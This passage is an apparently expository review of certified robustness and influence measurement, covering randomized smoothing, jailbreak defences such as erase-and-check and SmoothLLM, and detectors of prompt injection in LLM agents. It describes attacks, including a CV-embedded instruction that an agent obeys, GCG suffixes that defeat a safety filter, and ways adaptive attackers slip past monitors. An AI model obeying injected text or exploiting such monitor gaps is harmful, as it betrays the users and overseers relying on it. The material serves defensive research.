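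Sec doesn't measure security in the usual sense either, as the paper acknowledges. If the attacker's wording made the model add the same security hole to every program, the altered code would still identify the task, so Sec would still be 3 bits.

A second theorem in the paper is about filters that simplify a prompt before the model reads it. If the task can still be recovered from both filtered prompts, they must share at least as much information as it takes to identify the task, less an allowance for errors. In the paper, this minimum is 1.2 bits for one standard set of programming problems and 1.7 bits for another. A filter that goes below the minimum loses part of the task. But the shared bits describe the user's request, so they don't measure how much influence the attacker has left.

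## When does added noise turn a limit on information into a proof?

The bottleneck models of Alemi and colleagues added noise after a learned encoder had processed the picture. An attacker could look for a small change to the picture that the encoder would amplify beyond what the noise could hide. Randomized smoothing adds noise to the picture itself, where the defender can assume a limit on the size of the attacker's change and no network has yet amplified it.

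The method works with any existing classifier, called the base classifier. The defender adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of the picture and has the base classifier label the result. The defender repeats this many times with fresh noise and returns the most frequent label. If the vote is clear enough, the defender can calculate a length below which no change to the picture can overturn it.

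### How much of a change gets through the noise

Suppose the attacker shifts the picture by a length (L2 norm) of δ before the defender adds noise. Someone who sees one noisy copy could weigh the evidence for "no attack" against "this attack" by comparing how probable each makes that copy. If n is the noise along the direction of the shift, the natural logarithm of the ratio is

(δ² − 2δn)/(2σ²).

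The noise in all other directions cancels. Since n averages zero without an attack, the average of this logarithm, which is the KL divergence between clean and attacked copies, is

δ²/(2σ²).

The data-processing inequality also holds for KL divergence, because running two signals through the same procedure can't make them easier to tell apart. So whatever the network computes, the labels it gives to attacked copies diverge from those it gives to clean copies by at most δ²/(2σ²) nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

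The same expression limits the attacker's influence. On a CIFAR-10 picture with values from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.5 is enough to move every entry by up to 2 steps of 1/255 in either direction, which gives the attacker a control budget of more than 7,100 bits. If σ is also 0.5, one noisy copy can carry at most 0.72 bits about which change the attacker chose.

This limit proves something about the answer only when combined with the margin of the vote, because even a tiny influence can flip a clean vote of 51 to 49. The limit also applies to a single noisy copy. 100,000 copies can carry up to 100,000 times as much information, and averaging that many would recover the attacker's picture to within about half a step per entry. A large enough margin gives a proof because the attacker can move the chance that one noisy copy gets a particular label only so far. If that chance starts far enough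 above one half, it stays above one half.

### The certified radius

Let p_A be the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy of the clean picture the most common label, A. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change shorter than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A)

can alter the majority label. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, because a bell curve has 99% of its weight below the point 2.33 standard deviations above its centre. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, R is 1.16. If only 90% of copies get label A, R falls to 0.64, and at 60% it is 0.13. (When the defender also knows the runner-up's probability p_B, the radius is σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), which is at least as large.)

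The proof uses the worst base classifier that still gives label A to 99% of clean copies. Its errors all lie beyond a flat boundary, at right angles to the attacker's shift and 2.33σ from the picture, because that is where the shift makes copies most likely to land. A shift of length δ leaves the picture 2.33σ − δ from the boundary, and label A keeps its majority until that distance reaches zero. Any real network with the same p_A does at least as well, so the defender doesn't need to know its layers, weights or training.

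KL divergence gives a valid but smaller radius. For A's share to fall from 99% to 50%, the divergence must reach at least 1.61 nats, which takes a shift of 0.90. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* cites Pinsker's inequality as a way to turn a KL limit into a limit on an event's probability. That inequality is simpler but even weaker.

| How the defender gets from noise to a certificate | Radius for σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99 |
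|---|---|
| KL divergence and Pinsker's inequality | 0.49 |
| KL divergence, calculated exactly for two outcomes | 0.90 |
| Worst possible classifier (Cohen and colleagues) | 1.16 |

Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can improve on the last row using the vote shares alone. For every longer change, some base classifier has the same vote shares on the clean picture but gives a different majority label after the change.

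### The differential-privacy route

An earlier proof came from differential privacy, a standard for computing statistics from a database without exposing any one person's record. If one record changes, the probability of any set of results can rise to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small allowance a. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) treats a picture as the database and its pixels as the records. The paper's system, PixelDP, was the first certified defence to work on networks large enough for ImageNet.

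If the noise gives this guarantee for every change of the permitted size, the answer can't change as long as the top label's average score exceeds

e^(2ε) × (runner-up's average score) + (1 + e^ε) × a.

With ε = 0.5 and a = 0.01, the threshold for beating a score of 0.20 is 0.57, so a top score of 0.80 passes easily. When a is zero, ε limits the max-divergence rather than an average such as KL divergence, and this difference matters for rare events.

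PixelDP can also add its noise after the first layers of a network. Lecuyer and colleagues must then constrain those layers so that they can't amplify a small change beyond a known factor. The bottleneck's encoder had no such constraint. The layers after the noise can be anything, provided they don't receive the original picture directly. For Gaussian noise, a later theorem by Cohen and colleagues certifies a much larger radius from the same votes.

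### What the noise costs

No one can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so the defender estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of an image to guess the top label and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on p_A with 99.9% confidence, so the certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Certifying took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. Sampling also limits the radius, which reaches only about 3.8σ even if the network gives all 100,000 copies the same label. Classifying an image without certifying it took about 100 copies and 0.15 seconds.

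The larger drawback is lower accuracy. In 150,528 dimensions, noise with a σ of 0.5 has a typical length of 194, which is 167 times the certified radius of 1.16. These are ImageNet results from Cohen and colleagues, who trained each base classifier on noisy images. An ordinary network of the same type is about 76% accurate.

| Noise (σ) | Accuracy without attack | Certified radius | Certified accuracy |
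|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and certifies to at least the given radius. A change of length 1 can move one entry across its whole range, or 1,000 entries by 8 steps each.

Newer systems often remove the noise before classifying. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) combines a diffusion model, an image generator trained to clean up noisy pictures, with a standard ImageNet classifier that scores 88.6% on clean images. The proof still holds because the denoiser counts as part of the base classifier. But denoising in more steps introduced more randomness and lowered accuracy on unattacked images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trained the classifier to handle the denoiser's mistakes,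 which raised certified accuracy on handwritten digits from 89.8% to 92.0% at a radius of 1.25.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much higher figures for CIFAR-10. It limits the L1 norm, the sum of the sizes of all the changes. A limit of 3 covers repainting any one pixel in any colour, and at that limit the certified accuracy is 81.0%, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in the same comparison. However, the method calculates how noise passes through a linear approximation of the network, and the theorem of Cohen and colleagues doesn't need that approximation. Linear approximations predicted the effect of single-pixel changes poorly in the experiments described earlier, so the 81.0% is a weaker kind of guarantee. The earlier methods in the comparison depended heavily on how the base classifier was trained. At a limit of 0.5, they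 certified 56% to 70% of images when it had trained on noisy pictures, and about 10% to 13%, close to guessing, when it had not.

### Hiding pixels instead of blurring them

Gaussian noise works well against changes that are small in Euclidean distance, but repainting a few pixels can be a large change by that measure. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, hide most of the picture instead. For each vote, they keep k of the d pixels at random, mark the rest as missing, and have a network classify what remains.

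The certificate follows from counting. Suppose the attacker has changed ρ pixels. There are (d choose k) ways to pick the pixels to keep, and (d − ρ choose k) of them avoid every changed pixel. The chance of keeping at least one changed pixel is therefore

Δ = 1 − (d − ρ choose k)/(d choose k).

If none of the kept pixels were changed, the network receives the same input as it would without the attack and gives the same label. The attacker can therefore affect at most a share Δ of the votes, and the majority is safe if p_A − Δ is more than one half. Images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels. If the defender keeps 45 and the attacker changes 8, about 62% of the votes involve no changed pixel, so Δ is about 0.38 and the majority is safe if p_A is above 0.88.

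The next table gives the best results for each dataset. The certified change is a median, so at least half of the test images keep their correct label no matter how an attacker changes that many pixels. The last column gives the attacker's control budget for a change of this size.

| Dataset | Pixels kept | Accuracy | Accuracy of an ordinary network | Certified change | Control budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
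| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 96.7% | 99.1% | 8 pixels | 126 bits |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 78.3% | 93.0% | 7 pixels | 226 bits |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 61.0% | 76.2% | 16 pixels | 590 bits |

The counting argument covers all 2^226 seven-pixel changes to a CIFAR-10 image with 11,000 votes, whereas testing each change would be impossible. Its bound is also conservative. The strongest attack Levine and Feizi tried on the MNIST classifier needed a median of 31 pixels, so the true limit for a typical image is between 8 and 31.

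Keeping more pixels improves the network's accuracy but also raises Δ. On MNIST, the certified change rose to 8 pixels at k = 40 or 45, then fell to 4 at k = 100, although accuracy kept rising.

A certificate of this kind doesn't depend on how many bits reach the classifier in total. Levine and Feizi compared their method with one that replaces the discarded pixels with random values instead of marking them as missing. They set both methods so that the same share of votes would certify an ImageNet-sized picture against a change to one entry. If every possible picture were equally likely, each vote would use 116,168 bits about the picture in their method and 50,590 in the other, because the network in the other method can't tell which values are genuine. Their method passes over twice as much information but also gives larger certificates in practice. Its proof limits only how often the attacker's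 pixels reach the classifier and puts no limit on the rest of the picture.

### Changes to every entry

The usual L-infinity limit lets an attacker change every entry a little. Gaussian smoothing works less well against such changes as the number of entries grows, because each entry is a separate noisy channel and the divergences add up. If the attacker moves each of d entries by ε, the length of the change is ε√d and the divergence is dε²/(2σ²). For changes of 8/255 and a σ of 0.5, the divergence is 8.7 bits on a CIFAR-10 image and 428 bits on an ImageNet image.

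A certificate with radius R therefore covers an L-infinity change of only R/√d. The radius of 1.16 covers 5.3 steps out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 steps on ImageNet, where the smallest possible change to a stored picture is one step. Certifying 8 steps on ImageNet would take a radius of 12.2. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, this would require a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

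Cohen and colleagues showed that their guarantee is tight, so a defender can't improve it by analyzing the same votes better and would need different noise or more knowledge of the network. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) lists several negative results for smoothing, as well as an attempt to reduce the input's dimension before adding noise.

Larger images can tolerate more noise, so the barrier isn't absolute. Cohen and colleagues point out that an image of 224 by 224 pixels remains recognizable at noise levels that ruin one of 56 by 56. Averaging each block of 4 by 4 pixels cuts the noise to a quarter, so the larger image can tolerate four times the σ. Since √d is also four times as large, the certified L-infinity change stays the same. This works only if the classes can be told apart without fine detail, which the noise hides. On ImageNet,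 a σ of 1 already reduced accuracy to 44%.

### Certificates for text

Words are discrete, so defences for text delete or replace parts of it rather than add Gaussian noise. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends smoothing to models that generate text about pictures, but leaves finding a suitable noise for prompts as an open problem.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes erase-and-check, a method that gives a guarantee without added noise. It uses a safety filter that classifies prompts as harmful or safe. If an attacker may have appended up to 20 tokens to a harmful request, the method checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. The system rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions. One version is the original request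 without the attacker's tokens, so if the filter flags that request, no suffix of up to 20 tokens can get it through. At about 15 bits a token, 20 tokens give the attacker about 300 bits of control, which the method covers with 21 checks.

The method certified 92% of 520 harmful prompts when it used the language model Llama 2 as the filter. With DistilBERT, a small classifier trained for the task, it certified all 120 harmful prompts in the test set. Without the erasing, a search against DistilBERT reduced its detection rate to zero by adding 12 tokens.

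The computing time depends on where the attacker can write. If the extra tokens form one block anywhere in the prompt, the system has to try erasing every block. With DistilBERT, this took 0.3 seconds per prompt for blocks of up to 30 tokens. If the tokens can be scattered, the system has to try erasing every subset. A prompt of 20 tokens has 60,460 subsets of up to six, and covering six scattered tokens took 28 seconds on average.

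A filter that rejected everything would have a certified accuracy of 100%, so the figure means little without the false alarm rate. DistilBERT passed at least 98% of safe prompts in all three settings. Llama 2 wrongly flagged more safe prompts when it had to check more versions, because each version is another chance for a false alarm. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker only adds tokens, so it doesn't cover a harmful request reworded so that the filter fails to recognize it.

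Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, came closer to randomized smoothing. Their system makes several copies of a prompt, changes a share of the characters in each at random, and runs the model on every copy. If at most half of the replies are harmful, it returns a harmless one. Replacing 10% of the characters in suffixes found by GCG, the gradient-guided search described earlier, cut their success rate below 1%. Robey and colleagues also calculated the probability that this defense stops an attack. Unlike Cohen's theorem, their calculation requires assuming that the attack always fails once k or more characters of its suffix have changed.

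In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) tested the assumption on two models with 7 billion parameters and found it false. On Llama 2, the success rate of GCG suffixes fell roughly exponentially as more characters changed, but levelled off at about 1.3% instead of reaching zero. They replaced the assumption with the weaker assumption that an attack with at least k changed characters succeeds with probability at most ε.

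In their example, a 240-character prompt ends in a 100-character suffix, and the system changes 24 characters in each copy. The fitted curve gives k = 6 for an ε of 5%. At least six of the 24 changes land in the suffix 97.8% of the time, so each copy stops the attack with a probability of at least 0.978 × 0.95, or 93%. By their formula, a vote over ten copies fails about twice in 100,000.

The weak point is ε, because the formula requires the 5% to hold for each suffix separately, while the fitted curve averages over many. If one suffix in 20 survived nearly every change and the others never did, the average would also be 5%, but that suffix would get past the vote almost every time. An attacker who knows about the defence would look for such a suffix. Kumarappan and Mehrotra note that attacks written in ordinary language by another model need a higher k. The result predicts how the defence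 will do against attacks like those measured, but it isn't a certificate in the sense used for images.

Later methods also vote on altered text. *CluCERT* (2025) masks some words, replaces them with words of similar meaning and takes the most common label, which protects against changes to a few words. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) randomly removes parts of the user's text but keeps the developer's instructions and the chat template, which an application needs to work.

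Certificates against poisoned training data also depend on a margin. Deep Partition Aggregation splits the data into separate parts, trains a model on each and lets the models vote. One changed example affects only one part, so it can move at most one vote from the leading label to the runner-up. A lead of 2k + 1 votes is therefore safe against k changes. To cover the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments, the leading label would need a lead of 501 votes, which requires at least 501 separately trained models. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) explains why long replies are even harder to certify. The certificate for one token holds only if the attacker cannot change any earlier token.

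### An injected paragraph is not a small edit

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a 2026 doctoral thesis by Narek Maloyan, proves a bound for models that return a decision. If, for 90% of inputs, no small edit can change the decision, then attacks limited to small edits can succeed on at most 10% of inputs, plus the share on which the model already gives bad outputs without an attack. Maloyan states that prompt injections and jailbreaks fall outside this bound because they aren't small edits. For them, the thesis has only a curve fitted to data, which Maloyan describes as a rough estimate and not a universal upper bound.

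The ablation certificate has the same limit. It requires more than half of the votes to use none of the attacker's text. If the attacker wrote 100 of the 200 tokens in a prompt, even a vote based on one random token uses the attacker's text half the time, so no certificate is possible. If the model needs to see 20 of the 200 tokens to do its task, the certificate can cover at most six changed tokens, even when the clean vote is unanimous.

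Erase-and-check can remove a long block of text, but its guarantee applies only when the original request is harmful and the filter recognizes it as such. In a prompt injection, the user's request is usually harmless and the harmful part is in the attacker's paragraph. Erasing that paragraph leaves a request that the filter correctly passes, so nothing guarantees that the system will reject the injected version.

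For many tasks, guaranteeing that the output never changes would also be the wrong goal. An assistant that summarizes a web page has to change its summary when someone adds a paragraph to the page, even if that person is an attacker.

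## Can influence from untrusted text be measured in bits?

A defender who can't forbid all influence from untrusted text might accept some and step in only when there is too much. That requires measuring influence, and security researchers had a way to do this for ordinary software years before language models came into wide use.

### Counting the values an attacker can set

In 2009, James Newsome, Stephen McCamant and Dawn Song published *Measuring Channel Capacity to Distinguish Undue Influence*, a paper about false alarms in taint analysis. Taint analysis marks all data that arrives from the network and follows it through a running program. It raises an alarm if marked data determines which instruction the program runs next, because attackers often take over a program by overwriting the address of that instruction. But a harmless program may also use network data this way. For example,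 a server might read a request's type and jump to one of ten routines.

Newsome and colleagues told the two cases apart by measuring the channel capacity from the network input to the address. In a deterministic program, this capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different addresses the input can produce. It is 3.3 bits when the input can select one of ten routines, and 32 bits when an attacker can write any 32-bit address.

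Newsome and colleagues analyzed x86 programs, the kind that run on ordinary PCs, without needing the source code. Their tool translated the instructions a program had executed into a logical formula, then used a solver to check whether any input could produce a given address. If only a few addresses are possible, the solver can list them all. If there are many, testing random addresses gives an estimate. For example, if three quarters of random 32-bit addresses are possible, the capacity is about 31.6 bits. They tested this method on alarms from vulnerable network servers, including the software that the Blaster and SQL Slammer worms had attacked in 2003. The measure correctly separated real attacks from false alarms, which an analyst would otherwise have had to do by hand.

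Counting possible outputs worked for addresses because harmless and hostile inputs differ greatly in how many addresses they can produce, and because an outsider never has a good reason to choose an arbitrary address. Neither is true of text that an assistant reads. Counting also fails because a language model that samples its reply gives every token at least a tiny probability, so every output is possible whatever the attacker writes.

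### Information added and information lost

In *Quantification of Integrity*, Clarkson and Schneider distinguish two kinds of damage that untrusted input can do. Contamination is the information about the untrusted input that reaches a trusted output, defined as the mutual information between the two, given the trusted input. Suppression is the information about the correct output that the actual output fails to convey.

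Suppose a program should repeat a trusted random bit, t, and an attacker supplies another random bit, u. The table shows three faulty versions of the program. XOR gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same.

| Program's output | Contamination | Suppression |
|---|---|---|
| t and u side by side | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| t XOR a random bit from the program itself | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| t XOR u | 1 bit | 1 bit |

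In the last row, a user who knows t and sees the output can work out u, so one bit of untrusted information has reached the output. Someone who sees only the output learns nothing about t, which is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. The first program adds the attacker's bit without losing anything, while the second loses the correct bit without the attacker's help. An injected paragraph can do either kind of damage to a summary, by adding an advertisement or by making the assistant leave out a product recall.

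Both measures, like influence in the mail assistant example, can be zero for an attacker who always sends the same thing. If u is always 1, the third program reverses every bit. Its contamination is zero because u was never in doubt, and its suppression is zero because a reader who knows about the reversal can undo it, even though a reader who doesn't know gets every bit wrong. Clarkson and Schneider also give a version based on the user's possibly mistaken beliefs about the input. Channel capacity also avoids the problem, because it doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends each input.

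### Geometric Information Flow

To apply mutual information to a language model, one has to specify how the untrusted text might have been different. In *GIF*, Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) vary a span of text by changing its embeddings, the vectors that the model assigns to its tokens. Their measure, Geometric Information Flow, adds a random Gaussian shift U with variance τ to every number in these vectors. They want to measure I(U;Y), which is how much the next token, Y, reveals about the shift.

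Calculating this exactly would mean averaging the model's output over every possible shift. For small shifts, Štorek and colleagues approximate it in three steps.

The first step is to find how the shift changes the model's output. The Jacobian J is a table of how fast the model's final hidden state changes with each number in the span, so a small shift u moves the hidden state by about Ju. Multiplying this by the model's output matrix W gives a change of about WJu in the logits, the scores from which the model calculates each token's probability.

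The second step measures how visible that change is. If p is the list of next-token probabilities, a small change in the logits moves the probabilities by an amount that depends on the Fisher information matrix F = diag(p) − pp^T. Combining the two steps gives

M = J^T W^T F W J,

which expresses the geometry of the output in terms of the span's own embeddings. For a small shift u, the KL divergence of the shifted output from the original is about ½u^T M u. Shifts that change the next token's probabilities a lot have a large value, and shifts that the model ignores have a value of zero.

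In the third step, a channel with the same local geometry replaces the model. Its output is a linear function of the shift plus Gaussian noise. Nobody adds this noise to the model. It stands in for the randomness of sampling a token. The information that passes through such a channel has an exact formula,

½ log det(I + τM),

where I is the identity matrix. This equals half the sum of log(1 + τλ) over the eigenvalues λ of M, which give the sensitivity of the output in each independent direction. If τ is 1 and the only eigenvalues above zero are 15 and 3, the result is half of log2 16 + log2 4, or 3 bits.

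For a large model, calculating M takes thousands of passes through the network. The working system therefore estimates the trace of M, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, by multiplying M by a few random vectors. Half of τ times the trace is never less than the formula above, and the two agree when τ is small. But in the example with eigenvalues of 15 and 3, the trace gives 13 bits instead of 3.

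### Where 82 bits come from

Štorek and colleagues illustrate the measure with an assistant that screens job applicants. Its instructions require five years of professional experience with Python and machine learning. One applicant has two years of JavaScript, but the CV contains an instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000, and the assistant follows it. The estimated flow into the recommendation is 82 bits from the injected instruction, 27 from the hiring criteria and 16 from the rest of the text.

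A token from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries at most 17.6 bits, so the recommendation would need at least five tokens to carry 82 bits. The recommendation is longer than that, so 82 bits is possible. But the figure may not be an actual amount of information, because the Gaussian channel outputs a list of real numbers, which has no such limit.

The trace can inflate the number further. If all of a span's sensitivity lay in a single direction, a trace score of 82 bits would correspond to only 3.4 bits under the log-determinant formula. The trace for a span is also the sum of the traces for its tokens, so longer spans tend to score higher. Adding scores across output tokens can count the same information twice. Clarkson and Schneider describe a user who runs a program twice and learns the last bit of a secret input, then its last two bits. The amounts sum to three bits even though the user has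 learned only two.

Štorek and colleagues don't give the value of τ used in the example or the rule for combining tokens. The trace score is proportional to τ, so doubling τ would turn 82, 27 and 16 into 164, 54 and 32. The ratios don't depend on τ, and they support the conclusion that the output was about three times as sensitive to the injected instruction as to the hiring criteria.

### What the theorem proves

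The theorem says that, for one next token,

I(U;Y) ≤ ½ log det(I + τM) + o(τ),

where o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ as τ approaches zero. The proof starts from the fact that I(U;Y) is the average KL divergence of the shifted outputs from their mean. Measuring the divergence from the original output instead can only increase the average. For small shifts, that larger average is half of τ times the trace, which matches the log-determinant formula up to terms that vanish faster than τ. The proof assumes that the hidden state changes smoothly near the original text. The proof checker Lean has verified it, which settles the mathematics but doesn't guarantee anything about a particular model at a particular τ.

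At any fixed τ, the error can be larger than the score. For example, a toy model might choose between "reject" and "approve", with each one-unit increase in a single embedding number adding 1 to the natural logarithm of the odds of "approve". If τ is 400, a typical shift is 20 units.

| Original probability of "approve" | Score from the formula | True information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0045% | 0.013 bits | About 0.8 bits |
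| 50% | 3.3 bits | About 0.9 bits |

In the first row, the formula accounts only for changes near the starting point, where the output hardly moves. It leaves out the larger shifts that make approval almost certain, so it gives about a sixtieth of the true information. In the second row, it extends a steep slope far beyond the point where the probabilities level off, so it gives more than one bit, the most that a choice between two words can carry.

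The first kind of error is the dangerous one, because an attacker replaces a sentence rather than altering it slightly. Once an injected instruction has made the model nearly certain to obey, small changes to the instruction may no longer affect the output, so text that determined the output could get a low score. Štorek and colleagues present zero flow as a useful finding for an agent that turned private notes into a public comment and left out a home address. A local score of zero means that slightly altering the address wouldn't have changed the comment, but a different address still might have.

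### Finding the attacker's text

These objections matter less if a defender uses the scores only to rank pieces of text. Štorek and colleagues tested such rankings on records of agents run by six open models on three benchmarks. AgentDojo and MSB contain prompt injections against agents that use tools, and AgentDAM tests whether web-browsing agents reveal private information unnecessarily.

For each action, the system ranked the earlier tokens by their flow into it. The researchers calculated the share of the top 5 or top 50 tokens that belonged to the injected instructions or the private information, and used that share to separate runs with a violation from runs without one. The table gives the probability that a run with a violation has a higher share than a run without one, averaged over the six models, where guessing would give 0.50.

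| Benchmark | Geometric Information Flow, top 5 and top 50 | Plain gradient, top 5 and top 50 | Attention, top 5 and top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 0.75, 0.91 | 0.73, 0.90 | 0.56, 0.84 |
| MSB | 0.84, 0.92 | 0.84, 0.92 | 0.53, 0.76 |
| AgentDAM | 0.64, 0.75 | 0.61, 0.74 | 0.54, 0.57 |

The attention method uses the weights with which the model combines information from different tokens. The plain gradient measures only how each earlier token affects the score of the token the model wrote. On average, the plain gradient does almost as well as the full method, so most of the full method's success comes from measuring sensitivity, and converting that sensitivity into information adds little.

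This test shows that the ranking finds the right text, but not that it works as a detector, because the researchers had already identified which tokens were hostile or private. In a more realistic test, a second language model was given only the one to three most influential spans, the user's task and the proposed action, and decided whether to allow the action. Its performance was 0.97 to 1.22 times that of the same model reading the whole record. With one span, it used about a third as many tokens as the full-record version on AgentDojo and MSB.

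The ranking also flagged an attack that AgentDojo had counted as a failure. The agent had emailed the attacker's address, but not with the contents the attacker wanted. The injected text accounted for 31% of the measured flow into the address.

The method requires access to a model's internals, which outsiders don't have for most commercial systems. Štorek and colleagues therefore used Qwen 3 0.6B, a very small model, to calculate the flows for AgentDojo runs by Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 120B. The F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, changed by at most 0.7 percentage points. This makes the method much more practical, but the bits then measure flow through the small model, and the theorem implies nothing about flow through the large one.

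A separate check confirms that the ranking is more reliable than the estimated values. The researchers compared estimated traces with exact ones on 150 output tokens. Even the estimate that used the least compute ranked the input tokens almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The estimate that used the most compute still had a relative error of 36%.

### Deleting text instead of blurring it

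Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, avoid small perturbations by removing a whole piece of text. The influence of a span on an action is

log P(action | all the text) − log P(action | all the text except the span).

If an agent would send a payment with probability 99.99% after reading a web page and 0.01% without it, the page's influence is 13.3 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. This value applies to one action, whereas mutual information averages over possible texts, and it is negative if the page makes the action less likely. A local measure could miss the page's influence if the agent's near-certainty made it insensitive to small changes.

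When an agent is about to do something risky, such as sending money or deleting a file, CausalArmor calculates this influence for the user's request and for each tool result, then divides each score by the action's length in tokens. If a tool result has more influence than the request, another model removes suspicious instructions from that result, and the agent tries again without its earlier reasoning. CausalArmor uses a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, to calculate the influence because many commercial services don't return the necessary probabilities.

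In a simulated shop where the attacker could read the conversation and adapt to it, this reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 3.7%. The share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell only from 73.6% to 71.0%.

Deletion can also miss influence because, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, an attacker may be able to spread it over several spans. Suppose two web pages contain the same instruction and either one is enough to make the agent obey it. Removing one page leaves the other, so both get a score near zero. Removing them together would expose the attack, but 20 tool results have about a million possible combinations to test.

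### Influence that the user asked for

Even a perfect measure of influence would not show whether the influence was legitimate. A CV can supply up to one bit to a yes-or-no hiring recommendation, whether it lists real qualifications or contains an injected instruction. A recommendation that carried no information from the CV would be useless.

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, tested how much this confuses a detector. In their example, a user asks an agent to send money to Alice. The user supplies Alice's account number in one version, and the agent gets it from a banking tool in the other. The payment is identical and equally authorised, but in the second version it depends on outside text. The researchers built 24 such pairs and scored them with their own reconstruction of CausalArmor's measure, using Llama and Gemma models.

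With both scoring models, all 24 pairs scored as more attack-like when the number came from the tool. On the Llama model, this harmless change in where the agent got its information changed the score by 1.18 on average. A real attack, in which the payment was changed to an unauthorised one such as a transfer to someone else, changed it by only 0.53.

No threshold solves this problem. A threshold that raised no false alarms in these cases missed 75% of the unauthorised actions on the Llama model and 62.5% on the Gemma model. The 24 cases were designed to expose the problem, but it also occurs in ordinary tasks. Among 29 risky but legitimate actions from a benchmark, the user's request was the main influence in 75% of cases where the user had supplied the necessary value, and in 17% of cases where the agent had to look it up. A false alarm in CausalArmor is less disruptive than an outright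 refusal because the system cleans the tool's text and lets the agent continue. This helps explain why the agent still completed most tasks in the simulated shop.

A detector could also consider what the influential text means. Ahad and colleagues tested AgentWatcher, which uses a language model to check such text against written rules. When the outside text agreed with the user, AgentWatcher flagged 4 of 24 authorised actions and 21 of 24 unauthorised ones. When the text contradicted the user, it flagged all 48 actions, including the 24 that the user had asked for.

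A defender can also use mutual information as a filter, by measuring it between the outside text and the user's question rather than between the outside text and the model's output. *MINE* (2026) keeps the passages that share the most information with the question and discards the rest before the model reads them. This removes injected instructions unrelated to the question, but an attacker can write about the same subject as the user. When attackers adapted to the filter, 23.2% of their attacks on long documents succeeded.

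## When does a limit on bits limit the harm?

Measuring influence can miss an attack or raise a false alarm. A defender can instead put a hard limit on the attacker's choices, for instance by converting outside text to one of 1,024 codes before it reaches the rest of the system, so that the attacker can send at most ten bits. How much this reduces the risk depends on how often the codes would cause harm if nobody chose them on purpose.

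### Each bit at most doubles the risk

Let the attacker pick one of M = 2^b messages, and let p be the chance of harm when the system receives a random message, with all M equally likely. p is the average of M separate chances, one for each message. None of them is negative, so the largest can't exceed their sum, which is M × p. The worst chance of harm is therefore at most

2^b × p.

The same bound holds if the attacker knows the user's request and even the random numbers the model will draw, and chooses a message based on them. Such an attack succeeds whenever at least one of the M messages would cause harm, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the messages' separate chances. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proves this version for data analysis, where an analyst learns b bits about a dataset from one analysis and uses them to choose the next.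 If every analysis fixed in advance has at most a β chance of giving a misleading result, an analysis chosen using those b bits has at most a 2^b × β chance.

If random messages cause harm with a probability p of one in a billion, an attacker with ten bits can raise the risk to at most 1,024 in a billion, or about one in a million. This limit holds for any model and any attacker, however skilled, but a tester has to establish p. To be 95% confident that p is below one in a billion, the tester needs about 3 billion tries without any harm. The tests also have to resemble real use, because p depends on what users ask.

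The protection weakens quickly when several messages feed into one decision. Three ten-bit messages give the attacker 30 bits, which can multiply the risk under random messages by up to 2^30, or more than a billion. Even if that risk is one in a billion, the limit then guarantees nothing. Separate decisions are less of a problem because their risks only add. Over a million decisions, each with at most a one-in-a-million risk, the expected number of harmful ones is at most one.

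### One bit that approves a payment

Now suppose the attacker sends a single bit, where 1 means "approve the payment" and 0 means "reject it". If the system acts on the bit, a random bit sends the money half the time. The bound on the attacker's chance of success is then 2 × 1/2, or 100%, so it doesn't limit the harm.

Adding harmless messages doesn't tighten the bound. With 1,023 harmless codes and one that approves the payment, p falls to 1/1,024, but the factor rises to 1,024. Whenever one message is certain to cause harm, p is at least 1/2^b, so the bound is at least 1 and rules nothing out. The bound is useful only if log2(1/p) exceeds b, which requires that no message reliably causes harm. Harm must also depend on something the attacker can't set, such as a rare software fault or an unusual request from the user. The bound therefore covers accidents that an attacker might try to provoke,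 but it gives no protection if the designer has let one of the messages trigger a dangerous action.

### Three bits at most and three bits on average

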